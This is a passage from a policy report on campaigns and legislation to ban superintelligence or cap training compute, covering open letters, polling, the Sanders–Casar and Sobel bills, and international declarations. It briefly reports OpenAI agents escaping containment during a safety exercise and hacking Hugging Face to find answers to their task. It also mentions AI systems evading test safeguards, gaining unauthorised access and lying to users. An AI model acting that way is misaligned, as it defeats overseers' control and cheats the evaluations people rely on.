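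The proposed safeguards are also weak against the greatest danger, which is that a government will use its domestic research police against its own citizens. Sharing control of the international system might let the American and Chinese governments stop each other from abusing it, but neither has much reason to object to the other's abuses at home. The agreement protects whistleblowers who report violations but gives no comparable protection to a scientist whom a government falsely accuses of banned research.

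### How delay weakens the plan

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it.

A month later, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" progress might cut the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has by as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling would after one year achieve what had previously taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Much of this gain could come from other companies learning methods that the leading ones already use, and a ban on new research would not prevent that unless the leading companies also kept those methods secret.

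Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders might have to choose between continuing a halt that a rival was secretly breaking and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. The agreement cannot rule this out, and a leader facing that choice might have only weeks to decide how much to trust the inspectors.

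## Who signed, and what they signed

Between March 2023 and September 2026, campaigners and AI researchers circulated seven prominent open letters and statements on advanced AI. None calls for a cap on training compute. Two call for a ban on superintelligence, and only one of those, which ControlAI wrote for Canadian legislators, also calls for an international agreement.

### What each text asks for

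The 2023 pause letter comes closest to a compute cap. Its main demand, a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, sets no limit in FLOP. But the Future of Life Institute also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows, and added that this point had arrived. Such a limit would have slowed the growth of training runs without capping their size.

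The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, is one sentence of 30 words. Signers call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't specify which governments should act, whether they need a treaty, or who would decide that scientists agree. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* describes the demand as an international prohibition on research, though the words "international" and "research" are not in the statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it would only require adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His comment is in the launch release, which the institute's website now dates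 to March 2026 (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

ControlAI has asked British and Canadian legislators to support quite different measures. Its Canadian statement calls on the country to "negotiate an international 'trust but verify' regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". This is close to the treaty in *A Narrow Path*, without the thresholds. Its British *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, but asks the government only to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". An MP who signed it has not asked for a ban, a cap or a treaty. More than 70 MPs and peers went much further this year when they asked Andy Burnham for an outright ban.

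The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks for an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers leave the agreement's content to later talks between scientists and diplomats. They give examples, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons and forbidding it to pose as a human, but endorse no particular red line. Governments could arguably satisfy the call with an agreement that doesn't mention superintelligence.

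A year later, two of the groups behind that call, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, joined a third group in a more specific request, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The signers want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until developers can do it safely. Each company now sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it. The signers propose that governments use these private limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders can verify, and that an independent authority enforce the rules. On 24 September 2026, three months before the Red Lines deadline for a finished agreement, they asked governments to open negotiations immediately.

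Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the most cautious of the seven, on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) summarised the aim as being able to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The employees did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

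| Text | Organiser | Signers at the latest count | Ban? | Compute cap? | Treaty? | Regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 (August 2026) | No, a temporary pause | No, but endorses slower growth in compute | No | Yes |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society and others | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Only of uses or behaviours to be agreed later | No | Yes | Through the agreement |
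| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 (August 2026) | Yes, until two conditions are met | No | Not mentioned | No |
| British campaign statement, undated | ControlAI | About 120 legislators (May 2026) | No | No | No | Yes, and nothing else |
| Canadian campaign statement, 2026 | ControlAI | At least 9 MPs and 7 senators, plus AI researchers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
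| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | 1,324 employees (2 August 2026) | No | No | No, only tools that one might need | No |
| Statement on RSI, September 2026 | AI Safety Connect, CeSIA, The Future Society | 22 organisations and 9 individuals (28 September 2026) | Only limits on self-improving AI | No | Yes, negotiations on thresholds | Yes |

### The signers and the counts

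The Statement on Superintelligence has by far the most signatures, though sources give different totals. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's page for the statement showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō, but a month later the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. Some of that increase may come from merging other petitions. Totals can also fall, as the pause letter's did, from 33,705 in February 2026 to about 31,800 in August.

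Anyone can sign either of these letters online, so the totals do not measure expert opinion, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, for instance, describes the pause letter's more than 33,700 signatories as "experts".

The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, and five Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Steve Bannon, who rarely supports the same causes as Rice, signed too. The Red Lines call has fewer signers, but some of them matter more to a treaty because they work in China. They include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua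 University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from insiders at AI companies, had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to a copy of the public list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison, a software developer and blogger. A tally quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the early signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The share of researchers who signed is probably higher, because those percentages are based on LinkedIn headcounts that presumably include sales and office staff. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

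OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore not a revolt by employees. The signers asked for preparation for a slowdown, and two leading developers were willing to support that request in public last summer.

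ControlAI's British list of legislators includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster, and one MP appears on it twice. The Canadian list understates support because Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. The other Canadian signers include Liberals and Conservatives.

People can also be wrongly counted as supporters. Online posts credit the political scientist Francis Fukuyama with the 2026 essay in Persuasion that called for prohibiting superintelligence. The essay appears to be by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, so it is not evidence of Fukuyama's view.

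### What a signature costs and what it can achieve

Signers commit to nothing. Signing brings no inspections and puts no chips under guard, and a signer who later changes course breaks no law. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and then founded his own AI company, xAI, according to Space War. No laboratory paused, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its *Statement* (2026), issued after Anthropic had raised the idea of a pause, that the 2023 letter "was not heeded".

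Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has signed both the Red Lines call and *Pacing the Frontier* while leading research at a company that is trying to automate AI research. This is consistent with *Pacing the Frontier*, which explains that its signers turned to the government because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But their signatures don't show what their companies will do without an agreement.

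Signing is riskier for some people than for others. Of the 1,134 employees on the first day's list, 267 withheld their names, which suggests that nearly a quarter saw some risk in being identified. A member of parliament who signs takes a public position that voters and journalists can bring up later, while a retired admiral or an actor risks little more than ridicule.

A public letter can show people that others agree with them. An engineer who privately worries about superintelligence may say nothing because colleagues seem unconcerned, and the colleagues may be silent for the same reason. Once they have all signed a public list, each knows that the others worry and that everyone else knows it too. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge, and it matters for a halt because nobody wants to be the only one to stop. The Future of Life Institute says the purpose of the Statement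 on Superintelligence is to create it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz (2025) gives his reasons for signing. In a passage that a blog reposted, he says that common knowledge of the need for a rule against building superintelligence clearly did not yet exist.

There is a little evidence that this works, at least among people who follow AI closely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. He revised his published probabilities largely because of the letter, and partly because of other events in the previous two months. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed the letter, was glad to find a consensus across the laboratories.

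However, readers of a letter learn only that its signers agree with what it says, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* want different things. One signer from OpenAI wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to many superintelligences. Another OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Both can sincerely ask for the tools the letter requests, so a signature alone doesn't show support for a halt.

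### Objections to the wording

Critics complain that "superintelligence" is too vague a term for a ban. The Future of Life Institute has used two definitions. Its statement describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while its launch release describes AI that can outperform all humans on most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defined it as AI vastly more capable than humans. According to Digital Watch, Meta and other companies also use the word to promote their most ambitious models, so a ban on anything called "superintelligence" might cover products that no signer had in mind.

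Mowshowitz responds by reading the statement as a rule that nobody should be allowed, at least under present conditions, to take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that the statement's loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence for years. If they are right, he argues, any reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development in the meantime, so they have little to object to.

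That is a good reply to people who think superintelligence is remote, but it is less useful to a regulator, who would have no reliable test for applying the rule. This may not matter much for an open letter, since people can agree that superintelligence is dangerous before they agree on where it begins. A treaty needs a definition of where it begins, and the signers have not supplied or endorsed one.

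Nate Soares of MIRI has the opposite complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, that its authors knowingly understated their fears. Its opening line says that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. Soares found this an odd way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or at least a 90% chance. He compared it to engineers who suspect that a bridge will collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which he thinks the public will take to mean AI systems that break into other companies' computers, whereas many signers mean the end of humanity.

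Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and right. In his view, a letter's drafters have to trade strong wording against the number and importance of signatories. He thinks these drafters got about as much of both as they could, though he would have said more about extinction. This tradeoff explains a pattern across the seven texts. The British legislators signed a request for regulation, and company leaders signed a request for tools. The bluntest demand with a large number of signatories was in a statement that was open to anyone and that nobody would have to carry out.

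Opponents of *Pacing the Frontier* accused its signers of seeking profit or preparing an international tyranny. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had expressed concern after finding their work cited in the 2023 letter.

### What the polls measure

Polls reach people who would never sign a letter. In a September 2026 survey of American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

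CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The strongest evidence of public support for a prohibition comes from a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure includes the 30% of respondents who said never.

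The 64% supports the statement well, since the statement's first condition is much the same. It gives less support to MIRI's halt, which might last for decades, and the pollsters did not ask about compute limits. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went well beyond the result when he announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% chose development as quickly as possible, but the full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), classes 16% of adults as content with development under current conditions and another 16% as ambivalent. Tegmark's 95% includes most of the first group and all of the second.

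The answers in this poll also depended on how the pollsters asked. Respondents first read that superhuman AI might follow human-level AI within months or even weeks, that it could bring enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated several policies one at a time and could support as many as they liked. An "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe got 64% support, but regulating AI "like software" got more. At least 28% must therefore have supported both, although a government could hardly do both at once. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but their favourite option was heavy regulation.

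The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, made people choose. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points according to its *AI Toplines* (2026). The main results are in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*:

| Choice offered to voters | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
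| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |

Voters want rules on AI. They favour a ban by almost four to one when it is the only rule on offer, but reject one by three to one when they can choose standards instead. Campaigners for a ban and their opponents can therefore both truthfully cite the polling. The pollsters asked about more powerful AI in general, so some voters who preferred standards might still want to prohibit superintelligence. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of the American voters Bryson Gillette polled in October 2026 opposed companies building superintelligence.

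Pollsters can also write the alternatives so that one of them is hard to refuse. In a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, another Future of Life Institute campaign, 80% preferred a vision in which humans stay in charge, children are safe, privacy is strong and companies answer for harm. The alternative was fast progress with few heavy rules. A respondent who cared only about children's safety would have chosen the first vision and been counted as supporting everything else in it.

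Wording has this much influence partly because many people have not thought much about the subject. Only about half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had often thought about AI's long-term effects on society, and the rest were forming an opinion as they read the question. Knowledge seems to matter as well. Of those who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% considered human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

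People can agree about an issue without giving it much weight when they vote (its salience), and politicians have little reason to act on a concern that nobody votes on. Ortutay and Sanders found that people in both parties worried about the speed of AI, but few Americans thought either party was better at handling it. Many were more immediately concerned about jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main fear was self-driving trucks taking his work.

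Public opinion could change fast. In a discussion of AI polling at the magazine The Argument, one speaker worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care. Another recalled that ending the constitutional right to abortion had polled badly for years, but that surveys did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. The magazine expects that voters would support far-reaching measures if AI caused some of the widespread harm they fear.

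## What legislatures and governments have done

As of early December 2026, no government has endorsed a halt on superintelligence or a cap on training compute. Legislators in Washington and London have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but neither bill is law or has the support of its country's government. More than twenty governments have signed declarations on advanced AI that call for safety tests and common standards but would let companies keep training larger models.

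### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

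Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers AI that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. The other covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the wording of the annotated treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The sponsors' early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar and included AI that merely matched humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would also have outlawed AGI. Under the later wording, a court would still have to decide which domains to count before it could tell whether a system outperformed humans in most of them.

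The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits, and companies could not use one internally. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists systems' ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify their own functions.

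Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the ban would make today's AI illegal. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the leading models seem to fall under the ban as Reason quotes it. The ban might also cover many weaker models, since deceiving humans is one of the traits it names and current models already lie to users. It also extends to possession, so it could apply to someone who had downloaded such a model for private use.

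Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason complains that prosecutors would need to prove only recklessness, not intent.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would in effect impose a temporary compute cap. Companies would immediately have to pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

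The threshold is the same as in ControlAI's licensing plan and ten times MIRI's ceiling. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% utilisation would reach it in about a month. Because the pause has no end date, its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause, perhaps unintentionally, by leaving its posts vacant. If the president disliked the pause itself, he or she could quickly appoint officials who would write lenient rules. A long pause would also become less strict as algorithms improved.

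The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors' summary adds export controls and cooperation with allies but includes no method for checking whether other countries comply. Congress can instruct a president to seek a treaty but cannot negotiate one itself. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

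Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

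In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a shorter, "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement was an important priority for the new Congress and that some Republicans might support it. The bill would resemble one of ControlAI's four prohibitions. Its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term that the September bill uses once without defining, according to Reason.

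### Other proposals in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, targets the data centres that house computing power. A moratorium would slow the growth of computing capacity, but companies could still use their existing chips for a very large training run.

An earlier Senate bill on testing advanced AI, S. 2938, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket's summary. That is ten times the threshold for Sanders and Casar's pause. Congress could change the bill's definition by approving a rule from the Secretary of Energy, which would be quicker than passing a new law each time algorithms improved.

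*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Khanna's request emphasizes inspection more than the Sanders and Casar summary does, but a legislator's statement does not commit the American government.

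### The British Parliament

Months earlier, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had prompted a debate in Britain's House of Lords on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Hunt cited the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed that scientists stop experimenting on human embryos after 14 days. Another peer argued that the committee had helped set a global standard long before science made the forbidden experiments possible, and that superintelligence was at a similar stage (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

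The Warnock rule shows that a country can set a limit early and that others may follow. But its limit is easy to measure, in days since an embryo began to develop, and nobody has a comparable scale for AI. Also, no government believed that experimenting on embryos after the fourteenth day would bring it military dominance. A peer who had co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI for nine years noted that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach to AI eight years earlier, and that nobody had followed the recommendation.

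In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and more than ten other MPs from several parties backed amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it would let the Secretary of State order data centres in Britain to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort. The amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. ControlAI, which advised on the text, describes the amendment as a proposal.

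Shutting down a data centre could stop a dangerous system, but only if the system was running in Britain and ministers noticed in time. Ahmed reported in July that Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, considers Britain completely reliant on American and Chinese models. Many of those models run abroad, where a British minister could not order a shutdown.

Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. In a PoliticsHome article announcing the bill, Sobel argued that a superintelligence would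 endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. ControlAI gives the same reason why countries should act without waiting for their rivals.

### What the British bill would do

The British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel was free to change the draft before introducing it. A court might find this definition easier to apply than the American comparison with human intelligence, since it names the institutions at risk. But it could also cover a hacking program that disabled police computers and could do little else. Developers would also struggle to find out, before building a system, whether it could defeat the intelligence services.

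Under ControlAI's draft, developing a superintelligence would be a crime if done intentionally or recklessly. Courts would presume a substantial risk whenever a developer's work had materially improved any of four abilities:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into causing serious harm
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, including weapons

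The abilities count only if the AI can use them without meaningful human direction. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. Even so, frontier models have been getting much better at hacking, so their developers could begin a trial with this presumption against them. A developer could not use its good intentions or compliance with its own safety code as a defence.

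The draft is more precise about recursive self-improvement than the American bill. It would ban AI systems from carrying out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI shapes the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could still use AI for research if employees approved each of these stages. The rule's effect would depend on how carefully they did so, since an engineer who approved hundreds of proposals a day could comply while providing little oversight.

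An individual could receive a life sentence for developing a superintelligence. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with daily fines if the offence continued. Courts would have to order the government to seize the weights, code and hardware involved, and normally to destroy them. The prohibitions would also apply to the British government and its armed forces.

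The draft would require the Secretary of State to monitor compute and keep a public register of regulated suppliers, giving priority to the largest, but it sets no ceiling on training compute. Each supplier would record its customers, how much computing capacity they received and, where known, what they intended to use it for. Any supplier, even an unregistered one, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips to break the law.

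These records would cover some of the same facts as MIRI's international chip register, but the British government would hold them. Under the draft, officials could use the information only to carry out their duties under the Act or to investigate and prosecute offences. Parliament might have to change that rule before Britain could share the records with foreign inspectors under a treaty.

Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI companies, has its headquarters in London, so the ban could affect it directly. Google might comply or move the research to California.

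Stan reported that the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time and they usually lack government support. Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which made more conventional recommendations on 14 September. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reports that the committee called for new AI legislation and that Sobel argued for a single regulator with the power to enforce it. The committee's report has more weight than one MP's bill because it represents members from both Houses, but the government does not have to accept it.

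Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, has also pressed for limits. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake would use a debate on 26 October to ask the government to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement. In November, Davies (2026) described the debate in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* as the first in the House of Commons on that subject.

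### The British government's answers

The government told reporters in September that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. It gave its fullest official answer on 28 September, after Lord Goldsmith asked what discussions ministers were having with other governments about an international approach to regulating superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield, replying for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned no talks about a ban, a compute limit or a treaty.

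Wood instead described how Britain's AI Security Institute exchanges information with similar bodies abroad. Britain also chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which includes the United States, France and the European Union. Wood added that Britain's existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems where people use them. A company could train a far more capable model before such regulation applied, because nobody outside the company would be using it yet.

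The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has been more ambitious abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that Burnham wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The MPs and peers who wrote to him in September had asked him to use that presidency to build a coalition for a treaty against superintelligence, but he has not adopted their proposed ban. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found in October that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

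### Two declarations by governments

On 21 September 2026 leaders from several continents issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal posted on the Finnish president's website. They warned that AI systems had recently evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious accidents.

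In their last request, which comes closest to the treaty proposals, the leaders asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution might eventually supervise a halt. But the leaders set no limit on compute, whereas MIRI's agreement would prohibit companies from exceeding one. They also did not propose that developers stop while states met about a model that had crossed a capability threshold.

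Their emphasis on testing before release also leaves a gap, because a company could use an unreleased model to do AI research for months. Many supporters of a halt expect superintelligence to arrive this way, and the precursor ban in the Sanders and Casar bill covers internal use for this or a similar reason.

The appeal had 22 signers when it appeared, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and they represented 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission. The signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and Bahrain. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. The Dutch prime minister's signature is notable because the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, but the signers made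 no promise about those machines.

France organised its own declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signers. Of these countries, only France had not already joined the September appeal. The declaration also added ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society organisations.

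The signers of the Paris Call promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, explicitly including the risk of losing control of AI. They also agreed to publish test results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details, and to follow the safety standards of the relevant national authorities, with independent evaluators checking the models. A government with strict standards could use the promise to hold developers to them, but it would require little of companies in countries with weak standards. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signers had set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

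Prime Minister Mark Carney signed both declarations for Canada, but neither commits his government to seek the verified international ban that some Canadian legislators want.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump repeated his opposition to international control of AI, calling it a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. According to Roll Call, he also said that whoever won superintelligence would win, and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Other leaders there called for cooperation, according to Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026).

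Trump also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. Used that way, the word would cover an ordinary chatbot, and supporters of a ban would have to explain that they mean something else. His remark about winning is clearer, because it presents superintelligence as something the United States should try to obtain, which is the opposite of the policy in the Sanders and Casar bill.

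Xi Jinping visited the White House the same week, and Cappelletti reported that officials expected AI safety to be central to the talks. Sanders urged the two leaders to agree on limits, including a ban on superintelligence, and compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Neither government has since endorsed a halt or a cap.

China's public position is friendlier to international governance, though no closer to a ban. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quoted Xi as telling a conference in Shanghai that AI should stay under human control. It also quoted a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who responded to Dario Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" as harmful to global AI governance. A government could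 hold all these views and still race to build superintelligence if it believed its engineers could control it. Chinese officials have not publicly offered to stop large training runs or admit inspectors in exchange for an American halt.

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres cannot require states to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press them to meet the deadline. He did not ask for a compute limit or a ban, though such a framework could include either.

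### The official texts compared

The British row for Sobel's bill relies on ControlAI's draft for its details on compute and monitoring.

| Text | Ban on superintelligence? | Compute limit? | Binding? | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US, September 2026) | Yes, permanent | Temporary pause at 10^25 FLOP | Only if enacted, and only under American law | A federal department would monitor frontier systems; no method for checking other countries |
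| Superintelligence bill (UK, September 2026) | Yes | No ceiling | Only if enacted, and only under British law | Suppliers of compute would record customers and report suspicions |
| Emergency shutdown amendment, NC12 (UK, March 2026) | No | No | Only if enacted | None; ministers could order data centres to shut down |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September 2026) | No | No | No | Outside testing of models; states would explore an institution to enable verification |
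| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | No | No | No | Independent evaluation, overseen by national authorities |
| Guterres's call (23 November 2026) | No | No | No | Independent oversight, with details left to states |

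## Why no government has sponsored a treaty

More than twenty governments signed appeals for AI safety testing in 2026, but none has proposed a halt. There are at least six plausible explanations, and several may be true at once. They have to account for both the lack of a treaty and the lack of a sponsor. A working treaty would need the consent of the United States and China, but any government could sponsor one without anyone's consent by publishing a draft and inviting others to a conference.

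### Two rivals and a prize

The two countries that matter most may each expect to gain from racing to build superintelligence, and may not trust the other's promise to stop. A simple game-theory model shows how this could keep both from agreeing to a halt.

Suppose two governments each choose to halt or race. If both halt, each gets a payoff of 3. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets −8. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an average payoff of 1. Suppose also that racing might cause a catastrophe that subtracts 100 from each country's payoff, whichever country caused it.

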